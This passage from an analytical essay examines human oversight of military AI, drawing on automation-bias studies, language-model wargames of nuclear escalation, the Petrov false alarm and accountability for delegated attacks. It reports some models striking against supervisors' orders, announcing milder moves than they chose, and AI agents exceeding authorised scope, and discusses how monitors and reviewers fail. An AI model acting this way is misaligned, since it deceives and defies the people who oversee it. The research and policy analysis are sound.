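Green's second claim is harder to test because it depends on what governments would do without the promise of oversight. A city council might well reject a risk score for welfare claims if nobody promised to check it, but a military at war would probably use targeting software anyway, and removing the oversight requirement would leave civilians with less protection. For wartime targeting, Green's demand for evidence seems more useful than his doubts about oversight itself. The public can't easily approve secret systems, but a legislative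 committee could see the test results in private.

Congress has so far concentrated on which AI systems the rules cover. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons, to mission planning, including software that generates target lists. An analyst at the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". Green would ask whether the reviewers such a rule requires can catch the software's mistakes.

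### How well safeguards for reviewers work

Researchers have tested several ways to make reviewers more alert, mostly on students and online volunteers. One of the best supported is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of this with 199 participants: having them decide first, making them wait for the AI's suggestion, and showing it only on request. With these designs, participants followed wrong advice less often than when they immediately got the advice with an explanation. They also disliked the most effective designs the most, so a ministry that lets its staff choose the interface will probably end up with a less effective one.

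Explanations of AI advice are popular, but they don't reliably help people judge it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept AI advice when it came with an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong.

A second reviewer may not catch what the first one missed, although many organisations assume they will. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) studied simulated flights with an unreliable automated aid. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems the aid didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unreported problems. This is discouraging for cases like Minab, where the alleged mistake was relying on a system that raised no alarm.

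In a related experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told one group of participants that they would have to justify their overall performance, and another that they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer errors of omission and commission than the other participants. It probably matters what an organisation holds people accountable for, because an officer who has to justify only how many targets she processed has a reason to check each one less carefully.

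In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who received a small payment for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right were about 19 percentage points more likely to overrule the chatbot when it was wrong. Wrong advice still made them less accurate than people without a chatbot. A targeting headquarters could give its reviewers similar feedback by investigating its strikes.

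Officials and companies have proposed remedies since the two incidents, but these have much less evidence to support them. No published test shows how often labeling intelligence as AI-written leads readers to check it. According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's alerts about old data failed on the day they mattered most, though nobody has said how many bad targets the alerts had stopped before then.

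Governments could test how well reviewers catch AI errors more easily than they seem to assume. A ministry could plant 20 false statements in the AI-written papers for an exercise, such as an outdated warehouse record or a claim about cargo that the manifest doesn't support, and count how many its reviewers catch. It could then repeat the exercise with a second group who write down their own view first and a third who have half as much time. Even 20 planted errors would reveal a large difference between groups, such as 15 caught by one and five by another.

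## AI advice and the risk of escalation

Escalation is a step that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict. AI could make it more likely in three ways. A model may recommend more force than experienced officials would. Faster analysis and faster weapons may leave leaders less time to reconsider. The automated systems of two rivals may also react to each other and cause a clash that neither government intended. Most experiments so far have tested what models recommend, since such tests require little more than a scenario and a set of possible moves.

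### Early wargames with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations, and scored how far each model's actions escalated the conflict. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most of the models occasionally took a violent or nuclear step. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues with similar results for 12 later models. Some of those models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't reduce the risk.

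Researchers need a human baseline to judge whether a model is too aggressive. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts, who played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, with language models that played the same game in separate simulations. One later researcher calls the models significantly more aggressive than the experts, while others say only that the models can be more aggressive. These researchers agree that changes to the scenario shifted the models' choices.

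### Payne's nuclear crises

An experiment on nuclear crises produced much more alarming headlines. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale that reached 1,000, but gave the models only verbal descriptions.

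In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing. Threats didn't work well. After a move at or above the tactical threshold, the opponent de-escalated only 18% of the time.

GPT-5.2 won more often and escalated further when the scenario included a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak on the scale rose from 175, which is nuclear posturing, to 900, which is above a threat of strategic nuclear attack. Payne suspects that training taught the model restraint, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome it. He can't prove this from outside the company, and other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed.

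The 95% figure also seems to include some games in which a model only made a threat, because Payne counts a score of 450 or more as tactical use and a threat of strategic attack scores 850. His university, King's College London, describes the same 95% as threats of nuclear strikes. An accident rule made some moves more escalatory than the ones the models chose. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule raised a lower choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum.

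More importantly, the rules reward escalation. The side that makes the more escalatory move usually gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough territorial lead wins the game. Two games ended on the last turn with a nuclear strike that counted as a knockout. Both invented states have nuclear missiles on submarines, so a real leader who did this would have to expect retaliation and wouldn't call it a victory. No people played under these rules, so nobody knows whether experts would have escalated less.

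### Single recommendations and their consistency

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) from CSIS and Scale AI asked eight models for individual recommendations instead of having them play a game. Half of the 151 scenarios concerned escalation. In those, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order.

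The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. The average share of nuclear answers varied greatly with the state being advised, at 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. A year earlier, CSIS had published a broader test of diplomatic preferences, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work on foreign-policy advice that also found wide differences between models and between the countries they advised.

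Models often gave different answers to the same question:

| Model | All five answers were the same | Some answers were nuclear and others weren't |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% of questions | 13% of questions |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

Two officials who ask DeepSeek the same question could therefore arrive at a meeting with very different advice, each believing it to be the model's usual answer. Staff can guard against this by asking the question several times and reporting how much the answers vary. But consistent advice can still be dangerous. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

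It may seem strange that one experiment found nuclear use in almost every game and the other in fewer than 2% of answers. Part of the explanation is what each one counts. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98^31 = 0.47.

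A small risk in each decision can add up to a large risk over a long crisis. Other differences, such as the threshold, the scoring rules, the deadlines, and an opponent that retaliates, must account for the rest of the gap.

Jensen and colleagues had no human comparison group either. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) had one, but it consisted of students. The study used four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland. The six models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round, but in only 16% to 33% in the second. Students and models both chose more severe actions as the crises continued. But the models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation, so an official who judged the advice by its tone could have missed that it was becoming harsher.

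The claim that models recommend more force than experts do therefore rests mainly on Lamparth's 2024 comparison, which used much older models. There is far better evidence that the models' advice is inconsistent and depends on details an official might not think about.

### Whether the model or the game causes escalation

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the risk of escalation to the texts that models are trained on. Famous books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires rivals to believe they would use them. They express their doubts in private meetings, which the training texts don't cover.

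League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the games causes the escalation. They had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, and let the players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, and did so again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

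League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that this can't settle the matter. They propose several hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only whether players receive a goal and whether they choose from a menu. Both explanations could be partly right, since a goal may prompt a model to draw on the coercive strategies in its training texts.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland in which all eight models escalated more when the scenario's framing emphasised coercion. One model, playing the United States, reached the highest escalation score while telling few lies. A government that monitored its AI only for deception would probably miss such escalation.

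### From simulated crises to real governments

People playing a wargame can launch a missile just to see what happens, because nobody dies. This familiar weakness matters less for an AI model, which has nothing to lose in a real crisis either. But a model may follow the historical record instead of responding to events in the game. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. A model that repeats history in this way could give poor advice in a new crisis, though that advice wouldn't necessarily favour war.

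Critics can also attribute the escalation to the researchers' prompts, and officials could write similar ones. In one scenario in Payne's games, a player read that its opportunity might not come again. A member of the cabinet's staff who asks how to stop the missile shipments by Friday gives the model a goal and a deadline, the two features that seemed to change the models' behaviour most in these experiments. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested. The cabinet's staff should ask again without the deadline and with a different goal, such as avoiding a clash at sea. If the advice changes, ministers should know which assumption changed it.

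Companies replace models every few months, so a result for GPT-5.2 may not hold for its successor. This is a good reason to distrust rankings of which company's model is the most warlike. But the new model may also be unsafe, so a ministry could repeat the tests before each update, using the prompts and documents its staff actually use.

The strongest reason for doubt is that leaders can reject advice. A prime minister would almost certainly refuse a nuclear strike proposed by software. Rivera and colleagues worry about a more gradual process, in which busy leaders come to rely on an adviser until they carry out its proposals with little thought. The risk seems greater for small steps, since a minister might approve a slightly closer naval patrol, and then another, if each came with a reasonable explanation. None of the simulations measured how often real leaders accept such advice, so their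 results can't be used to estimate how much AI raises the chance of war.

### Petrov and the false missile warning

Time for second thoughts mattered in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged that the alarm was false. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop*, he doubted it partly because it showed so few missiles, and the system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

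MIT Sloan Management Review describes Petrov as deciding whether to authorise retaliation. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that he decided not to alert his superiors, which better fits his rank of lieutenant colonel. By Keating's account, Petrov was in the loop for the warning, because the leadership would hear of an attack only if he reported it. He would have been on the loop if the system had passed on its alarms automatically unless he cancelled them. Either way, he was not in the loop for the decision to launch, which is what most promises of human control over nuclear weapons are about.

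Some invented numbers show why five missiles were a good reason for doubt. Suppose that on a quiet night the chance of a real attack is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in a thousand. Suppose also that half of all false alarms show only a few missiles, while only one real attack in a hundred would, because a country that starts a nuclear war has reason to fire hundreds at once. When the alarm shows five missiles, the odds that it is false are

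(0.001 × 0.5) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.01) = 50,000 to 1.

If the same alarm came during a severe crisis, when the chance of a real attack might be one in a hundred, the odds would be only five to one. An officer who knows the political situation can take that into account, but a rule written in peacetime may not reflect it.

Suppose the system had sent its alarms straight to the leadership, with officers supervising it from over the loop. The officers could have tested it beforehand against sunlight on clouds. They could also have set an operating limit that sent any alarm showing fewer than 20 missiles to a person unless radar confirmed it. Either step might have prevented a false report, but only if someone had thought of it in advance. A missile takes only about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so a review of the results the next morning would have come too late. Supervision over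 the loop was therefore suitable for designing and testing the system, but each alarm still needed a person in the loop.

MIT Sloan Management Review rightly warns against drawing too much from Petrov's case alone. Nobody knows how many false alarms good engineering prevented, or how many other officers would have reported the missiles. Petrov also had a fact he could interpret for himself. An officer who reads in a polished paragraph that an attack is under way may have no such fact, as with the false report on the Chinese ship.

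### How speed removes second thoughts

Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide, but faster weapons can take that time away. If missiles arrive in 30 minutes and analysts need 20 to check a warning, leaders have ten minutes to decide. Software that finishes the check in five minutes gives them 25. But if the rival's new missiles arrive in 12 minutes, leaders have only seven, even with the faster check.

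*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) expects leaders to have less time to reflect as each side tries to complete its decision cycle, Boyd's OODA loop, before the other does. When leaders notice this, they want systems that respond automatically, which leave the other side less time in turn. The paper compares this to unarmed combat, where fighters study each other before the first blow but then have to act on trained reflexes, because stopping to think would expose them to attack.

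The comparison fits missile defence better than it fits most strategic decisions. A ship's crew may have only seconds, while a cabinet considering a blockade can usually wait until tomorrow. A government can protect that time by keeping fast automated systems separate from decisions that can wait. For example, its air defences might fire automatically at an incoming missile but have no power to strike the base that launched it.

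### When two automated systems react to each other

Two systems can each follow a sensible rule and still cause a crisis together. Suppose the cabinet has imposed its blockade, and both sides use software to assign patrol drones. The cabinet's software sends an average of 1.2 drones for every rival drone in the area, and the rival's software sends 1.1 for every drone it detects. Each full exchange then multiplies the number of drones by 1.2 × 1.1, or 1.32. After ten exchanges, two drones have become 32.

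If the cabinet's software sent only 0.8 drones for each rival drone, the multiplier would be 0.88 and the patrols would shrink. Whether patrols grow or shrink depends on the product of the two governments' ratios, and each government knows only its own. A government could therefore test its software perfectly and still fail to foresee escalation.

In one of Payne's scenarios, about the credibility of an alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Each result comes from a single game, but they illustrate why testing one system alone is a poor guide to how it will behave with another.

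Accidents add to the risk of escalation. Under Payne's rules, a nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of coming out one to three steps higher than the player intended. At 10%, if two sides each made ten such moves, the chance of at least one accident would be 88%. Only the player that had an accident knew about it, and some models tried to use their accidents to look more dangerous. Feldman and colleagues think military AI is prone to such accidents because its parts are tightly connected and hard to see into.

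In an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, which Chivvis and Kavanagh cite, participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. In Chivvis and Kavanagh's own workshop on a Taiwan crisis, once intelligence suggested that the adversary had taken people out of the loop, experts struggled to interpret its moves and couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had decided on them.

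Automated systems might also learn to restrain each other. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) examines how AI agents use public messages to signal their intentions and build informal rules. But a message helps only if the other side can rely on it. In Payne's games, 60% to 70% of the actions Claude chose at the higher levels were more severe than it had announced.

Some of the dangers require supervision over the loop, because someone who approves a single drone flight can't see the whole pattern. Feldman and colleagues describe a practice on ships with the Aegis air defence system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and prepares sets of automatic behaviours, which the captain can activate. A similar board could limit the blockade's patrols to six drones in any area, however many the rival sends. This would stop one side's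 patrols from growing, even if the board knew nothing about the rival's software. The board could also name an officer to call the rival after an accident. The rival would be more likely to believe the officer if he or she could suspend the patrols at the same time.

### Whether better information could calm a crisis

Many crises are dangerous because leaders don't know what is happening, and AI could help with this. If satellites and radar each give a false alarm on one night in a thousand, and their faults are independent, both will give one on the same night only once in a million nights. Software that compares them quickly could give a leader good reason to wait. The benefit mostly disappears if both feeds pass through one program that makes the same mistake with each. Requiring both to agree also leaves more real attacks unconfirmed. If each detects 95% of real attacks, the two together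 will confirm only about 90%.

Analyzing a rival's intentions is harder. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes how models judged the 2026 Middle East conflict as it unfolded, using only the information available at the time. They were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones with many actors. At first they expected the fighting to be contained quickly, and only later described it as escalating. A cabinet that trusted the early analysis might have stayed calm because of a mistaken forecast.

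TechSpot quotes James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, as saying that AI "may strengthen deterrence by making threats appear more credible". Payne's results give some reason to doubt this. GPT-5.2 and Claude had the most credible reputations in his games, but opponents often exploited GPT-5.2's predictable restraint, and a game between two copies of Claude that treated each other's threats as credible ended in seven turns.

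Better surveillance can let both sides wait by showing that no attack is coming, but it can also frighten a rival whose missiles are safe only while they are hidden. If it reveals where the missiles are, the rival may use them before it loses them. In the blockade, the cabinet could safely share some of the information from its software, such as the positions of its own patrols, so that the rival's officers don't mistake a routine turn for an attack.

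## When supervision over the loop is justified

The argument for moving people from in or on the loop to over it has four premises:

1. Some decisions come too fast, or too often, for people to review them one by one.
2. Hurried review just before an action catches few errors.
3. Earlier choices about a system's design and limits do more to control what it does.
4. People can specify those limits, monitor the results and enforce the limits.

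If all four premises are true of a kind of decision, people should supervise its aims, limits and overall results instead of each case. Each premise is true of only some decisions, so the argument can't justify one position for everything an army or a ministry does.

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute that a last-minute human override is the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. The person has little time, works under stress, and usually has no more information than the system.

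Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, examine the opposing case in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. Supporters of human approval reason that people and machines each have abilities the other lacks, so the two together have more abilities than either alone and will make better decisions. Hill and Gerras reject that conclusion for high-intensity war. Their title refers to a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When they fall behind, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their clothes, and the supervisor, seeing none, orders the belt to go faster.

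### Decisions that come too fast

In cyber defence, people can't always review decisions in time. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. The average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. A defender whose repairs wait two days for approval may be too late. The tracker's projected average of one minute by 2028 is much less certain. A first attack somewhere in the world also doesn't mean that every network is attacked that day.

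Sometimes an organisation creates the time pressure itself, as the invented headquarters does by setting its software to propose 1,000 targets a day. Hill and Gerras assume that commanders won't be able to slow the "decision clock". This is plausible for incoming drones and missiles, but much less so for fixed targets.

The Cipher Brief article suggests that when reviewers can't keep up, an organisation can slow the system or narrow its work until real review is possible. Otherwise, the organisation should admit that the system is effectively making the decisions and design the controls accordingly.

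### What late review catches

Hill and Gerras predict that officers will clear a backlog in three ways. Officers may approve many recommendations as a bundle. They may defer to the software without following the checking procedure, as one of Lavender's users reportedly did. Or they may change the system's settings without permission, for example so that it handles more decisions alone or shows them less information about each one. All three shorten the queue while allowing the organisation to go on believing that a person decides every case. The article gives no measurements of how often this happens.

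More time would not help every reviewer. The Cipher Brief describes a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained cloud systems for the US government. Pentagon rules restricted foreign access, so "digital escorts" in the United States entered the engineers' changes, often without understanding them. No AI was involved, but the result was the same kind of formal approval.

Reviewers also need to look at the right evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw an AI coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that raised no alarm, because their generic checks couldn't reveal the particular fault. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small study that used an AI model as the reviewer. In all 20 reviews where the model looked up a source line contradicting a wrong figure, it corrected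 the figure. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where it never looked at such a line.

These results support the claim that late review often fails, but they also suggest a way to improve it without removing the reviewer. A headquarters could show the newest satellite image next to each target's database record and require the officer to compare them. Sometimes only a late review can take account of a recent change, such as a bus stopping beside the target.

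### How earlier choices control more

In Santoro's main example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so operators look for clues in a van's movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro argues that if the clues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the operator is relying on intuition while tired and under stress. In either case, someone has to decide how many missed attackers to accept in return for sparing innocent drivers. He thinks doctrine, law and accountable leaders should settle this in advance.

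A hypothetical example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 white vans carry fighters. At a loose setting, the software flags 90% of those 20 and 5% of the rest. At a strict setting, it flags 60% of the 20 and 0.5% of the rest.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters' vans flagged | 18 | 12 |
| Innocent vans flagged | 49 | About 5 |
| Innocent vans left if an operator catches 40% of these mistakes | About 29 | About 3 |

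The strict setting protects far more innocent drivers than the operator does, although it misses eight vans carrying fighters instead of two. The person who chooses the setting therefore has more control over the outcome than the person who approves each attack. But the operator still helps at either setting, so the example is no reason to remove the operator when there is time to check.

Critics reply that combat is too varied for a model trained on past cases. Santoro answers that if a situation is too new for a well-trained model, a single operator under pressure probably can't handle it either. That may be true, but the operator can hold fire because something seems odd, while a model that is confidently wrong will carry on. A system could also hold fire if engineers can build a test for unfamiliar cases that works in the field.

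Santoro also assumes in the reply that the operator and the system have the same information. Nick Ellison, the squad leader in Kirkuk who held fire in 2004, could see the panic on the gunman's face. An officer with a separate source of information like this can add a great deal at the last moment, but one who sees only the software's display usually can't.

Santoro still wants people to monitor the system as it runs. They would step in if they saw signs that it was failing as a whole, such as a change in the pattern of its attacks. This works for a fault that affects many cases, but it wouldn't catch one mistaken attack on a man who is secretly negotiating a ceasefire.

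### Whether limits can find the errors

Supervision over the loop can still include human review, because operating limits can send difficult cases to a person. The value of that review depends largely on whether the limits send the right cases.

Suppose a cyber-defence centre makes 1,000 decisions a day about which traffic to block and which computers to disconnect, and 20 are wrong. At first, officers must approve each decision, and they spend two minutes on each. They catch 8 of the 20 errors (40%), leaving 12.

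The centre then lets the software act alone on 800 cases and sends the 200 that fall outside set limits to officers, who spend ten minutes on each and catch 80% of the errors in them. Both arrangements take 2,000 minutes of work. If those 200 cases contain half of the errors, the officers catch 8 out of 10 and miss 2. Adding the 10 errors in the other 800 cases leaves 12 uncaught, the same as before.

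If the 200 cases contain only a fifth of the errors, the officers see 4 and catch an average of 3.2, so 16.8 remain. Choosing 200 cases at random would do just as well. If *s* is the share of errors in the 200 cases, the number that remain is

20 × (1 − 0.8*s*).

| Share of errors in the 200 cases | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| 50% | 8 | 12 |
| 80% | 12.8 | 7.2 |

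The new arrangement leaves fewer errors only if the limits catch more than half of them, so designers have to predict where errors will occur.

A buyer who compares AI systems only on accuracy can miss large differences in how much human review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. One likely reason is that the second system was better at flagging the cases it would get wrong.

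The severity of the errors can matter more than their number. Suppose the 200 cases contain only 4 of the 20 errors, but each of those 4 would disconnect a hospital and do ten times as much harm as an ordinary error. The total possible harm is then 4 × 10 + 16 = 56 units. Hurried approval that catches 40% of each kind of error leaves 33.6 units. The limits let more errors through but leave only 24 units of harm, because careful officers catch most of the hospital errors.

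The arrangement is weakest when many cases need attention at once. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a surge of correct warnings from AI monitors can overwhelm the people who handle them. If an attack raises the centre's 200 cases to 600, officers have three minutes and 20 seconds for each. Suppose the 600 cases contain 15 of the 20 errors, but officers now catch only 40% of those 15. They catch 6 and leave 14, which is worse than approving everything in a hurry. The paper recommends tracking how long staff take to review and fix a problem after a correct warning, and separately reporting the warnings that AI resolved without a person. If staff start taking longer, the centre can add reviewers or restrict the software.

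The centre also needs evidence that the other 800 cases don't need review. *Counting the Bandages* proposes that about 3/*q* checks of that kind of task should find no errors before review is skipped, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. The study's own threshold was 4.5%, which required about 67 checks. If the centre can accept only one error in 1,000 cases, it needs about 3,000 checks, which a busy centre could complete within weeks.

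Finally, the limits have to hold when the software has a reason or an opportunity to break them. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope. A written instruction to the model is therefore a weak limit unless a separate mechanism enforces it.

### One fault at scale and delegations that never end

A faulty update could make the centre's software mistake every hospital's backup traffic for an attack and disconnect 300 hospitals within a minute. Officers approving each disconnection might notice the pattern after the first few, because they work slowly. A limit on total disconnections can replace some of this protection. For example, the software might need a person's approval to disconnect more than three hospitals in an hour. The centre could also let each new version handle 1% of cases for a day before giving it the rest.

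Such limits are harder to use against missiles. A limit of five interceptions would protect friendly aircraft from a faulty system, but it would leave a ship undefended against a sixth missile. The crew would do better to restrict where, at what altitude and for how long the system can fire automatically.

People may also be unable to take back authority they have delegated. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that human control becomes harder to restore as armed forces buy more autonomous systems.

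An end date helps only if the commander could realistically refuse to renew, which requires a fallback that staff still know how to use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements only as AI agents demonstrate reliability. The requirements should also tighten if a system's error rate rises or an update changes how it works, until new tests justify relaxing them again. A good peacetime record is also weak evidence that a system will be reliable in a war where an enemy is jamming its sensors.

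### Responsibility for delegated acts

If nobody approves an individual attack, it may be unclear who answers for it. Existing law may fail to attribute a violation by an autonomous system to anyone, a problem that the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* calls the "accountability gap". According to the Jerusalem Post, commanders shouldn't take the blame for mistakes they could neither anticipate nor prevent, engineers may have finished their work decades before the attack, and states rarely volunteer to accept legal responsibility. The last person in the chain may therefore take the blame, becoming the "moral crumple zone".

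In 2019, governments in the Geneva talks adopted 11 guiding principles. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, one of them is that humans can't delegate responsibility for legal compliance to machines. This rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't identify who is responsible.

Military practice offers a partial answer. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew negligently causes a collision. She loses her command because she was responsible for building a crew that could act well without her. Filler argues that a commander who authorises a system to attack certain targets within stated limits likewise delegates the attack but remains responsible for it.

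This works only if the commander can reasonably foresee what the system will do. Filler thinks that using a system that is too unpredictable in a particular setting is itself a failure of command. He also distinguishes tracing a decision from being accountable for it. A log may show which data led to an attack, but a person still has to answer for authorising the system.

Responsibility can extend to several people. Santoro points out that military law already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. He wants to apply the same distinctions to those who design, test, buy and deploy AI systems.

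Suppose a drone that hunts missile launchers mistakes a water tanker for one and kills the driver. If trials had revealed this flaw and the commander still sent the drone to an area full of tankers, she was negligent. If the manufacturer hid the trial results, it bears most of the blame. If a sergeant widened the search area without permission, he is accountable for that. If everyone took proper care and the mistake was a freak event, perhaps nobody deserves punishment. The commander should still have to explain her decision, and the government can still compensate the family. Careful human crews also make mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment, so autonomous systems didn't create this problem.

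Armed forces have yet to settle many of these questions. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional development, says that Australian targeting doctrine doesn't set a standard for a soldier who acts on an AI recommendation. Without one, an investigator might ask whether the soldier should have rejected the recommendation, even if the soldier had no practical way to test it.

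Supervision over the loop could make responsibility clearer than hurried approval does. A signed delegation shows who chose the limits, while an approval log may record only an officer who had 20 seconds to look. But the person who signs must have the power to change or refuse the arrangement. Filler adds that refusing to use AI carries responsibility too. In his view, a commander who keeps a more predictable but less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm if a more precise AI system is available and works under rigorous constraints, even if that system is less proven.

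### Rivals' speed as a reason for weak limits

Governments often justify autonomy by pointing to their rivals. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, declared in its January AI strategy that "speed wins" and told the armed forces to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy calls for removing "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Defense Secretary Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

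Work has continued at the same pace. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had issued deadlines exactly two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

A rival's speed is a good reason to authorise some actions in advance. If an enemy can attack a network within minutes, a defender who needs an hour to approve each response will respond too late. But the need for speed doesn't justify weak limits on those actions, because software can check whether a target lies inside a permitted area in a fraction of a second. It also doesn't justify rushing decisions whose timing the rival doesn't control, such as whether to bomb a warehouse.

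The difficult trade-off is between testing and speed. An army that spends six months on trials may face a rival that fielded its system after one month. In its strategy, the Pentagon asks for new AI models within 30 days of their public release, which makes the trade-off harder. If a unit needs 3,000 clean checks to justify skipping review and gets a new model every few months, it may have to collect much of the evidence again each time. It could reduce this burden by automating routine tests and updating high-risk systems less often than office software.

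Burak Oktenli, in an article for the Modern War Institute, argues that strong limits allow greater speed, because commanders won't trust a system in combat unless they can control what it may do. This is plausible, but commanders under pressure may also use systems they have little reason to trust. The War on the Rocks essay accepts that Western forces need to match their rivals' capabilities, but argues that visible restraint helps democracies keep their allies and public support. A government that weakens oversight to strike faster could therefore lose the use of an ally's bases, even if it wins the engagement.

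### Five kinds of decision compared

Four factors together suggest whether people should be in the loop or over it: how often a decision arises, how much time it allows, whether people can reverse it, and whether they can measure errors.

| Decision | Frequency | Time available | Reversible? | Measurable errors? | Suitable position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence at sea | Rare, but with many objects at once | Seconds | No | Mostly in trials | Over the loop, within narrow limits |
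| Cyber defence | Thousands a day | Seconds to hours | Often | Usually, within days | Over the loop for reversible steps |
| Target lists | Hundreds a day | Minutes to days | Not after a strike | Partly, if staff investigate | Over the loop for searching, in the loop for strikes |
| Naval blockade | Once | Days | With difficulty | Hardly | In the loop |
| Nuclear launch | No use in war since 1945 | Minutes | No | No | In the loop |

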